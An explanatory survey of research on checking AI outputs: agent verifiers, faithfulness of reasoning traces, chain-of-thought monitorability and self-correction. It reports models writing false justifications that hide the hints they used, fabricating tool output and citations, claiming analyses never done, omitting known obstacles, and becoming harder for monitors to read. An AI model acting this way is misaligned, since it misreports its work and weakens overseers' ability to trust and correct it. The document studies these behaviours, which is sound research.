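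After testing 4,083 arrays, the checker found a matrix where this happened. The numbers in its top row were about −5.4 × 10²³, and those in its bottom row were smaller than 1. With the first entry of v scaled to −1, the second should have been about −10⁻²⁴, but the program returned 0. Multiplying by λ turns that error into a difference of about 0.5 between Av and λv, so the required equation Av = λv does not hold.

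The benchmark missed the fault because its correctness tests use just one random matrix of each size, with entries of ordinary magnitude. Its speed test generates many more matrices but never checks the answers.

This looks much more like an untested numerical edge case than reward hacking. The task called for speed, the shortcut is mathematically valid, and nothing in the paper shows that the solver was exploiting the tests. However, the solver delivered the shortcut even though its own later stress test, which used entries of very different sizes, had shown a failure on a 2×2 matrix. That is a reason to call the fault known, or at least knowable, but an agent can ignore a failed test without trying to deceive an evaluator. Either way, the checker's finding is useful because the program violated the stated requirement. In the selection test, though, the checker could only lose credit by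 refuting such a run, because the benchmark's own tests decided which runs were correct.

### Inspecting a graphical interface

Agents that operate a computer through its screen leave a record of screenshots and actions, but a setting may have changed without appearing in any screenshot. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAGEN, which checks such agents and seeks evidence that takes more effort to obtain only when easier evidence is not enough.

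The checker starts with the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. If these are not enough to tell whether the agent succeeded, it opens earlier screenshots. If the result is still unclear, it examines the live system by running commands or clicking through the interface. For example, if the agent was supposed to buy a book, the checker could open the shop's order page, which takes far fewer steps than buying the book.

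Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks attempted by a strong solver, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a weak one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the model behind all the checkers. By human labels, VAGEN's verdicts were right for 92.9% of the strong solver's runs and 93.4% of the weak one's. The same model reading the action history and the last 15 screenshots was right for 84.7% and 85.3%. The published precision, recall and accuracy allow an estimate of how many failed runs each checker accepted:

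| Solver | Checker | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reads the run | 89.5% | about 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VAGEN | 95.2% | about 11% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Reads the run | 76.9% | about 11% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | VAGEN | 90.1% | about 5% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from examining the live system. Without the tools for this, VAGEN's accuracy on the strong solver's runs fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% for reading the run alone. (These figures are lower because they use the benchmark's test scripts as the reference instead of human labels.) Direct control of the interface mattered more than the ability to run commands.

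The scripts were often wrong. They passed 55.9% of the strong solver's runs, while the human labels imply that about 65% succeeded. A script applies its rule reliably, but the rule checks for the particular result its author expected and can reject a different valid solution.

A checker that operates the live system can also damage the evidence. If it changes a setting, later checks will examine the checker's work along with the agent's. Cui and colleagues ran several checks in a row on one system, so they barred the checker from writing files or changing settings that served as evidence.

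### What happens when the record is incomplete?

Checkers often receive less than the full record. A developer may present a sequence of operations as one action, an agent may hand part of the work to another agent and see only its result, and software may drop old history to save space. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had each checker judge the same run from the full record, from a reduced version and from a version with the missing part restored. They tested seven checker models and four ways of prompting them on about 2,200 runs or pairs of runs from four benchmarks.

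The researchers counted only runs that a checker had judged correctly from the full record. When several operations appeared as one action, 31.0% of these correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared. The figure was 30.9% when another agent's work was hidden and 20.3% when earlier history was deleted and replaced with a marker. The last result may not hold when a good summary replaces the history instead.

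Losing a correct verdict is not always a mistake, because the checker may have abstained. Checkers that answered directly tended to switch to wrong verdicts, while those that first had to assess the evidence tended to abstain. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18.3% of its correct verdicts when it answered directly and 33.2% when it assessed the evidence first. If the missing steps were needed to settle the question, abstaining was right, and the checker with the higher loss rate may be the safer one.

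Restoring the missing part recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled only 5.2% of those that had survived, so most of the losses were probably not random changes in verdict. This also suggests that a short record does little harm if the checker can retrieve the original. VAGEN removes the agent's plans and opinions from its summary but keeps the screenshots available. For the weak solver, the summary raised accuracy from 82.8% to 85.0%.

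### When the checker's own tool is wrong

A checker that runs tests or queries has to interpret their output, which may be false. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this with *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. They asked models to judge whether C or C++ functions had a security flaw, and attached notes from an analyser. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a necessary safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing one was missing. One false assurance cited line 12 as a check on a value, when that line only returned an error code.

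False assurances led several models to miss more flaws, but false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations. With true notes, deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions, compared with 64% when it was given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points with false assurances. False alarms raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because they led it to look for the safety check and find it.

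Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts a search, while an assurance gives the model a reason to stop looking. Deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. It could have caught more of the false assurances, since it refuted 76% of them, and 79% of the false alarms, when the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately. Qwen-plus, however, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and some models flagged so many functions as flawed that a false note could hardly change their accuracy.

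The risky output for second-stage checkers is therefore a reassuring one, such as a report that all tests passed. Agent-as-a-Verifier made a similar mistake when it accepted the solver's own ranking of documents as proof. The effect's size may differ in practice, because Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and made sure that a reader of the function could disprove them. A real analyser's mistakes may be harder to spot.

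Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first experiment, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance. Adding a separate call worked better. This call checked every note against the code and showed the model which notes the code contradicted. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions set aside for the test. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

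The separate call has its own bias against warnings. It wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true assurances, so a developer who used it to filter out a tool's false alarms would also discard many real ones.

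## What does a trace that passes the check say about the answer?

A step check evaluates the text of a trace, but people usually want to know whether the answer is right or how the system reached it. The text alone is not enough to establish either. A solver can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and it can also write out a sound argument that played no part in producing the answer.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

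*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) uses an example to show that a check of the final answer can miss faulty reasoning. A model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply by 0.2, that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and that the answer is 12. The answer is correct because two mistakes happen to cancel, since 15% is 0.15 and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but such mistakes probably won't cancel on the next question.

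To estimate how common such answers are, Advani collected 10,734 traces from three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models answered school mathematics problems, science questions and multi-hop questions. Some prompts were plain, and others added reference material or an instruction to check the work. Other models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani averaged the scores for each trace and called the trace flawed if the average fell below 0.8.

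By this measure, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning, depending on the model, when averaged over the three kinds of question. Individual rates ranged from 44% for Mistral-7B on mathematics to 84% for Qwen-2.5-7B on multi-hop questions.

The rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. An average lets a long trace absorb a mistake that would sink a short one, and it matters whether a partly flawed step earns half a point. The paper's main text describes half points, but the judging prompt in its appendix allows only yes or no. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies a stricter rule, under which any invalid or unsupported step makes the reasoning flawed. Four invented traces show the difference:

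| Trace | Average with half points | Average with yes or no | Any bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, one partly flawed | 0.75, flawed | 0.50, flawed | Flawed |
| 3 steps, one partly flawed | 0.83, sound | 0.67, flawed | Flawed |
| 4 steps, one wrong | 0.75, flawed | 0.75, flawed | Flawed |
| 5 steps, one wrong | 0.80, sound | 0.80, sound | Flawed |

The five-step trace passes on average even if the answer depends entirely on the wrong step. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 but published the rates only for 0.8. The models listed as judges also differ between the main text and the appendix.

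The yes-or-no prompt asks whether a given context fully supports a step, so a true statement from general knowledge can also fail because the context does not contain it. This may partly explain why the rates were highest on multi-hop questions.

Human experts have found far fewer flaws in similar work. The rate for school problems in ProcessBench was 3.5%, against 44% to 63% in Advani's data, even though ProcessBench counts a solution as flawed if it has a single wrong step. The comparison is rough, because some of the solvers in ProcessBench were larger and the benchmark leaves out disputed solutions. Still, a gap this wide suggests that Advani's judges rejected many sound steps.

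The judges agreed fairly well with each other on a sample of 500 steps (a kappa of 0.66), but they could be making the same mistakes. Advani also trained a small classifier that reproduced the judges' verdicts with an F1 of 0.86. Its inputs were sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and features such as the length of the trace. These inputs contain little information about whether a multiplication is right, so the verdicts may partly reflect topic, length and style. The study is good evidence that small models can reach correct answers through bad reasoning, but it does not reliably estimate how often this happens.

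In the long traces of reasoning models, even a real error may not affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace connect, found that 79.6% of erroneous steps never connected to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The remaining 6.0% fed into a correct one, and only in those cases was the model right for the wrong reasons. A checker that fails a trace for any bad step would reject many traces whose argument for the answer is sound.

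### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The answer depends on the question as well as the written reasoning, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. Researchers cannot read most of the model's computation directly, so they change the input in a known way and look for signs of the change in the trace.

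*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) sets out a common version of this test. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. Suppose it picks A. The researchers choose another option at random, say C, and ask the question again with a line at the top claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. They count only the cases in which the model switches to C. A judge model then decides whether the new trace mentions the hint:

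faithfulness = (switched answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all switched answers)

If 200 answers out of 1,000 switch, and 50 of those 200 traces mention the professor, the score is 25%.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether two reasoning models mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

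Scores like these depend on what counts as a mention. The judge in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between a hint that merely appears in the trace and one that some step uses as a reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts a trace as faithful only if the model used the hint as a reason. Suppose a model mentions the suggestion of C in its trace, dismisses it, and then gives independent reasons for C. The trace would pass a test that looks for any mention but fail the one in *Lie to Me*. The stricter rule seems right, because the trace is misleading if the hint did change the answer. But the judges in *Lie to Me* saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so they would miss any later admission.

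Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint that the answer is C might lead the model to consider C first and recall facts in its favour, and those facts might decide the answer. The trace would correctly record the facts that decided the answer but not why the model thought of them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A low score on the hint test is therefore evidence that traces are incomplete, but the steps they contain may still have influenced the answer.

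*Thought Branches* (2025) offers a way to tell these cases apart. The researchers restart the model from different points in a trace and record how often it ends at each answer. If 20% of the continuations started just before a sentence end at C, and 60% of those started just after it do, that sentence accounts for much of the shift toward C. If the share instead rises a little with every sentence, the hint acted as a slight bias throughout.

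*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the link between trace and answer by inserting a fragment into the model's reasoning, such as a weak excuse for leaving Einstein out of an answer, and checking whether the model discloses the fragment's influence. The inserted fragments affected the models' answers, but the models did not disclose this.

### What developers report about their newest models

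Developers now often measure *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor, usually a second model, can infer some property of the solver's behaviour from what it is shown. This is a looser standard than faithfulness, because a trace can omit most of the computation and still reveal the property the monitor is meant to detect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such tests. In some, the researchers alter the solver's input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the solver took on a problem with few possible solutions, or predict from the trace whether the solver's code cheats. The score, like Balanced F1, combines the share of positive cases the monitor flags with the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged.

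Earlier results were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and that a monitor reading only the trace did surprisingly well compared with one that saw only actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape that reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it.

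Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. But OpenAI also reported that the evidence that Astra can evade monitors came largely from tests in which researchers told it to, that they saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

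Astra also scored lower in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything, so these qualifications do not explain the whole decline. According to the system card, most of the gap came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty traces. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length.

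The gap remained in two tests, one of which concerned health queries and a patient's opinion. In that test, the altered input shifted the answers of Astra, the newer model, but its traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". A checker that read only the traces would have learned less from Astra than from Sol, even though Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often.

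OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models, reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Training a model against a checker that reads its traces could make models even harder to monitor.

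### When does an unfaithful trace matter?

What a passing trace shows about the answer depends on what the trace is for. A user may treat it as an *argument* and accept the conclusion because the steps establish it. Valid steps and true premises are enough for that. Or the user may treat it as a *report* of what the system did, or why. A report has to match what happened, and an unfaithful one can pass every step check and still mislead.

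A mathematical proof is an argument, so its validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from. Suppose a solver has to find the sum of the first n odd numbers and answers n² only because the user hinted at it. It then writes a proof by induction. For n = 1 the sum is 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². The trace never mentions the hint, so it fails the hint test, but the proof is valid and anyone can check it.

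Knowing how a solver found a proof is useful only when the checker can make mistakes. A solver that starts from a conclusion and looks for steps to fit it may settle on a plausible step that doesn't follow, and step checkers often miss those. Working backward is therefore a reason to check the proof more carefully, but it is not in itself a flaw in the proof.

A medical recommendation is harder to classify. Suppose a patient writes that she has heard good things about drug A, and the solver recommends A over drug B because it is cheaper, needs fewer doses and worked in a trial. These reasons are all true and supported by the sources, so the trace passes. If she had said the same about B, the solver might have recommended B for its milder side effects and longer safety record, and that trace would have passed too.

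Unlike sound steps in a proof, sound steps here don't rule out the opposite conclusion, because the recommendation weighs several considerations and the solver chose which ones to list. A doctor who relies on it assumes that the patient's remark did not change the recommendation. That is an assumption about how the solver reached its conclusion, and the Astra health test shows that it can be wrong. The doctor can test it by asking the question several times with and without the remark, but not by rereading the steps. If the recommendation changes with the remark, the listed reasons did not determine it. The doctor could also ask for an argument that compares both drugs on every point that matters, so that less depends on the solver's impartiality.

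Valid logic does little to make an agent's account of its actions trustworthy. The inference in "I ran the tests and they all passed, so the fix probably works" is reasonable even if the agent never ran the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 records some instances in training where the model fabricated the output of programs, the contents of files or citations.

In another case, the model faced a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. Its private reasoning ended in a guess, but it told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges. A checker that read the private reasoning would have found the guess, while one that read only the explanation might have approved it. Anthropic infers that the model never did the analysis it described. A model can compute things it doesn't write down, but the open guessing in this trace makes it unlikely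 that it did the analysis that way. Anthropic found these cases in a review of about 1.5 million training episodes and doesn't say how often they occurred. In Anthropic's separate behavioural tests, Opus 5 misled users about as often as earlier models, or less often.

An account can also mislead by omission. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Persuasive but inaccurate reasoning can also sway a model that judges an agent's work. This may be why, in a British simulation reported by Exame, a monitor missed 51% of violations when it saw the full reasoning and the actions, but 19% when it saw the actions alone.

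Matching each claim in a trace to a logged tool call exposes claims about test runs that never happened, but it cannot establish a motive. If an agent deletes a file and writes that the file was a duplicate, a checker can confirm the deletion from the log and the second copy from a backup, but not that the agent deleted the file because it was a duplicate. A user needs to know the reason to predict which files the agent will delete next.

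## Can a model check its own work?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Someone looking for the two prime factors of 8,633 may need 24 trial divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that people can similarly find flaws in a proof without a correct one to compare it with. If checking is also easier for models, a model could improve its answers by checking them itself, without a second model or an answer key.

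Whether checking is easier than solving depends on the task. Checking a long multiplication by redoing it is about as hard as doing it the first time, and confirming by trial division that a number is prime takes as many divisions as finding that out.

Self-checking also assumes that a model makes different errors when checking than when solving. Suppose a model produces 600 correct solutions and 400 wrong ones, of which 300 come from a rule it has learned incorrectly and 100 from careless slips. When it checks them, it accepts 90% of the correct solutions and catches 90% of the slips, but it applies the same incorrect rule again and accepts all 300 solutions based on it. Precision is then 540/850, or 63.5%, hardly better than the solver's 60%. If it caught 90% of both kinds of error, precision would be 540/580, or 93.1%.

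The premise is more likely to hold when the model can run tests as well as reread its own text.

### Rereading without outside feedback

In 2023, several studies reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their first ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains came from using the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that arrangement, a right answer is safe and a wrong one gets another try, so accuracy can only rise. They repeated the experiments with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of review:

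| Model and test | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, every score fell. Some of the drops are small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so a two-point drop amounts to four questions. GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions is too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may push it towards one of them.

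Other gains came from a weak first prompt. On a test of writing under constraints, an earlier method of self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) write that models struggle to verify their own reasoning without an outside signal, and that correcting themselves often makes their results worse. They cite work on planning tasks by Stechly and colleagues (2024) to support this.

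Their own experiments, published in February 2026, show how repeated checking does this damage. They tested eight open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense problems. Each model writes its solution one step at a time and then judges whether the answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it identifies the first faulty step, and software restarts the solution from the step before. The method had reported gains of 20–40% when they used an answer key to identify the wrong solutions.

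When the models judged their own answers, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong ones but accepted only 66.9% of the right ones. By the end, they had made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. These percentages have different bases, so the net effect depends on the model's initial accuracy. A model that started with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones would lose about 6.5 right answers and gain about 2.5. At these rates, self-correction would improve accuracy only for a model that was initially right less than about 36% of the time.

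Asking for nine judgements instead of one did not solve the problem. When all nine had to agree before the model revised an answer, it made 6.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones. The models also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, probably partly because the right answers they recognised had already left the process.

The damage was concentrated in runs where the model flagged an error but could not locate it, or ran out of attempts. In these two groups, the process made 51% and 77% of the initially correct answers wrong, respectively. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return to its first answer in both cases, which made the net effect positive in nearly every round.

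### The blind spot

A model may know enough to correct an error and still fail to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, the beginning of the model's reply already gives the answer as 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. A model that corrects only the user's error has the necessary knowledge but does not apply it to its own reply. The *blind spot* measures the difference:

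blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, recovered from 97.4% of planted errors in school mathematics when they were in the user's message and 65.5% when they were in its own reply. Its blind spot on those problems was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Roughly speaking, when these models could correct an error in someone else's text, they failed to correct it in their own replies almost two thirds of the time.

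That average is for planted errors, which the models had not made themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases, depending on the model and the test. Presenting a small model's work as someone else's would therefore lead it to correct only a small share of its real mistakes. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

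The blind spot seems to come from training. Ordinary fine-tuning examples mostly contain polished answers, and the median example has no phrase such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large sets of examples written by reasoning models, the median example has 30 such phrases in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76%. On planted errors in school mathematics, its recovery rate rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message.

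Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. But every reply in this test contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence about current models that reason at length before answering.

### Do models resist corrections to their own drafts?

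Models tend to favour their own text when they judge quality, which could also make them reject valid corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation.

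Across 85 drafts by four mid-range models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that models were more likely to reject good edits to their own work. The comparison is imprecise because some of the other models were much stricter than others, with rejection rates from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they were judging.

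This result is compatible with the blind spot. The models here received a specific correction and only had to accept it, while Tsui's models had to notice the error without help. All the edits were also good, so a model that accepted every suggestion would have been right every time. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model can tell a good correction to its own work from a bad one. It also cannot separate the effect of a new conversation from that of a different model. That distinction matters for review by the same model in a fresh session, which the next section covers.

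### Ten agents and their first complete solutions

Agents that work in a terminal can check their answers by running a program or inspecting a file, as well as by rereading them. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how well ten such agents did this. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, using simple control software that did not tell it to verify its work.

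The researchers first had three language models read the record of each run to find out what the agent was checking. The models identified the tool call after which a complete solution first existed. They also classified the agent's first round of checks on that solution as exposing an error, supporting a pass or giving no usable result. The models did not see the benchmark's verdict, and a majority vote settled most disagreements.

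Software then replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to that tool call and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result. This let the researchers compare the agent's check with the true state of the solution at that moment, even if the agent changed it later. About 98% of the replays worked.

One task was to complete a proof in Coq, a proof assistant, and compile it. The agent filled in the missing parts, but the replay showed that this first complete solution was wrong. When the agent compiled the file, it got an error message, corrected the faulty line and compiled again, finishing with a correct solution. This run counts as one in which the agent detected and repaired its error.

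Agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions, so they rarely skipped this stage. Their checks detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check exposed an error, the solution was indeed wrong 92.65% of the time, but when a check passed, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time. Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. All these figures are averages across the ten agents, which differed a good deal:

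| Agent's model | First solutions right | Wrong solutions detected | Alarms right | Passes right | Detected errors repaired | Final solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 99% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 93% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 87% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 85% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 93% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

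The strongest solvers detected a smaller share of their own errors than the weakest one did. They are not necessarily worse checkers, because their errors are probably subtler than those of a weak model, whose first solution may crash as soon as it runs. The strong models were better at repairing errors, with GPT-5.5 succeeding three times as often as Qwen3.5-9B.

The work that agents did after their first complete solution raised average accuracy from 32% to 57%, whereas Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when models only reread their answers. The agents used newer models, but they also had information that the earlier models lacked, such as compiler error messages, which appear whether or not the agent expected its code to work.

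### Why an alarm is better evidence than a pass

It may seem odd that the same checks produce alarms that are right 93% of the time and passes that are right about half the time. The explanation is mostly the *base rate*, the share of solutions that were right before any check. Applying the average rates to 1,000 first solutions gives approximately these counts, ignoring the few checks without a usable result:

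| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 418 | 263 | 681 |
| Right solutions | 31 | 288 | 319 |
| Total | 449 | 551 | 1,000 |

The checker passed 90.25% of the right solutions and 39% of the wrong ones. Because there were more than twice as many wrong solutions as right ones, almost as many wrong solutions passed as right ones. The same imbalance makes the checker's alarms more reliable, because there were few right solutions to trigger false alarms.

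With a better solver, passes would instead be more reliable than alarms, as in the earlier example of GPT-5 checking easier work. If 900 of the 1,000 solutions were right and the checker's error rates stayed the same, 95% of the passes would be right but only 41% of the alarms. An agent that rewrote its solution after every alarm would then usually be rewriting a correct one.

The base rate explains only part of the difference. An alarm was about 6.3 times as likely on a wrong solution as on a right one, while a pass was only about 2.3 times as likely on a right solution as on a wrong one. One failed test can prove that a solution is wrong, but passing doesn't rule out errors the tests don't cover. Accepting only the solutions that passed would give a checker gain of about 20 percentage points.

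The classification also makes passes look weaker than an agent's considered judgement might be, because a check that only confirmed that a file existed counted as a pass if nothing else failed, and only the first round of checks counted. Some agents corrected their solutions after that round had passed. Conversely, a visible error counted as detected even if the agent did not notice it at first, so some of the failed repairs may be failures to read the output. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three models' labels were fully correct for between 77% and 87%.

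### Learning from a stronger model's checks

Luo and colleagues then tried to improve the agents by *distillation*, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Usually, the stronger model, or teacher, carries out the entire task. The weaker model, or student, then sees how to check and repair the teacher's solutions, but after training it has to check its own, which contain different mistakes.

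In their method, the student works until it has a complete solution. The teacher then takes over with the same history and files, checks the solution, repairs any faults and checks it again. The researchers keep only the runs whose final result passes the task's tests. During training, the student reads its own part of the run as context but learns to reproduce only the teacher's part.

With GLM-5.2 as teacher and about 7,500 training runs per student, the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved in one attempt rose in all three students:

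| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's full runs | Trained on checks of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The gains over the untrained models were 9.74, 16.85 and 11.61 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, training on the teacher's full runs lowered the students' scores by 6 to 26 points, while training on checks of their own solutions lowered one score by 2.2 points and raised the other two by 2.2 and 4.3.

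Better checking and repair explain only part of the improvement. The share of first solutions that were right rose by an average of 5.5 points, so the students apparently also learned something about solving the tasks from the teacher's corrections of their work. The net gain after the first solution rose by an average of 7.2 points, but this figure combines finding errors with fixing them, so it does not measure how much better the students became at finding them.

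Another experiment supports using the student's own attempts. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter model on the teacher's checks of solutions from different sources. It solved 33.3% of tasks after learning from checks of its own solutions and 29.2% after learning from checks of the teacher's solutions. Solutions from two other Qwen models gave results in between, but these varied too much between runs to rank them reliably.

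### Checking the checker's objections

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and judge them. They began with a separate checker. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The checker read each proof, listed its faults and gave a score of its own. Its reward was higher the closer its score came to the mathematicians':

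reward = 1 − |checker's score − mathematicians' score|

The developers saw that a checker could earn the full reward by correctly giving a proof 0 while describing a flaw that did not exist. They trained a second checker to read the problem, the proof and the first checker's report, and to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Mathematicians again supplied the training scores. The developers then multiplied the first checker's reward by the second checker's rating, so an invented flaw reduced the reward even if the score was right.

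On proofs not used in training, the average rating of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The second checker supplied both these ratings and the training signal, so the rise shows that the reports came closer to its standard. Ratings by mathematicians would be better evidence that the reports no longer contained invented flaws.

The model that wrote the proofs had the weakness one would expect from the earlier studies. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. To change this, they based 76% of its reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the quality of its self-assessment. The self-assessment earned credit for matching the checker's score and for describing the flaws accurately. Assuming that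 all descriptions are accurate, the rewards work out as follows:

| Checker's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and repairing it pays better still.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find and human scoring became slower. In the last two rounds of training, the developers replaced human scoring with repeated automatic checks. The first checker examined each proof several times, and the second checker voted on whether each reported flaw was real. A proof received the score given by its most critical reports if the second checker confirmed enough of them, and a score of 1 if it confirmed no flaws. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure again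 relies on the fact that confirming a reported flaw takes less work than searching a whole proof for one. The developers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

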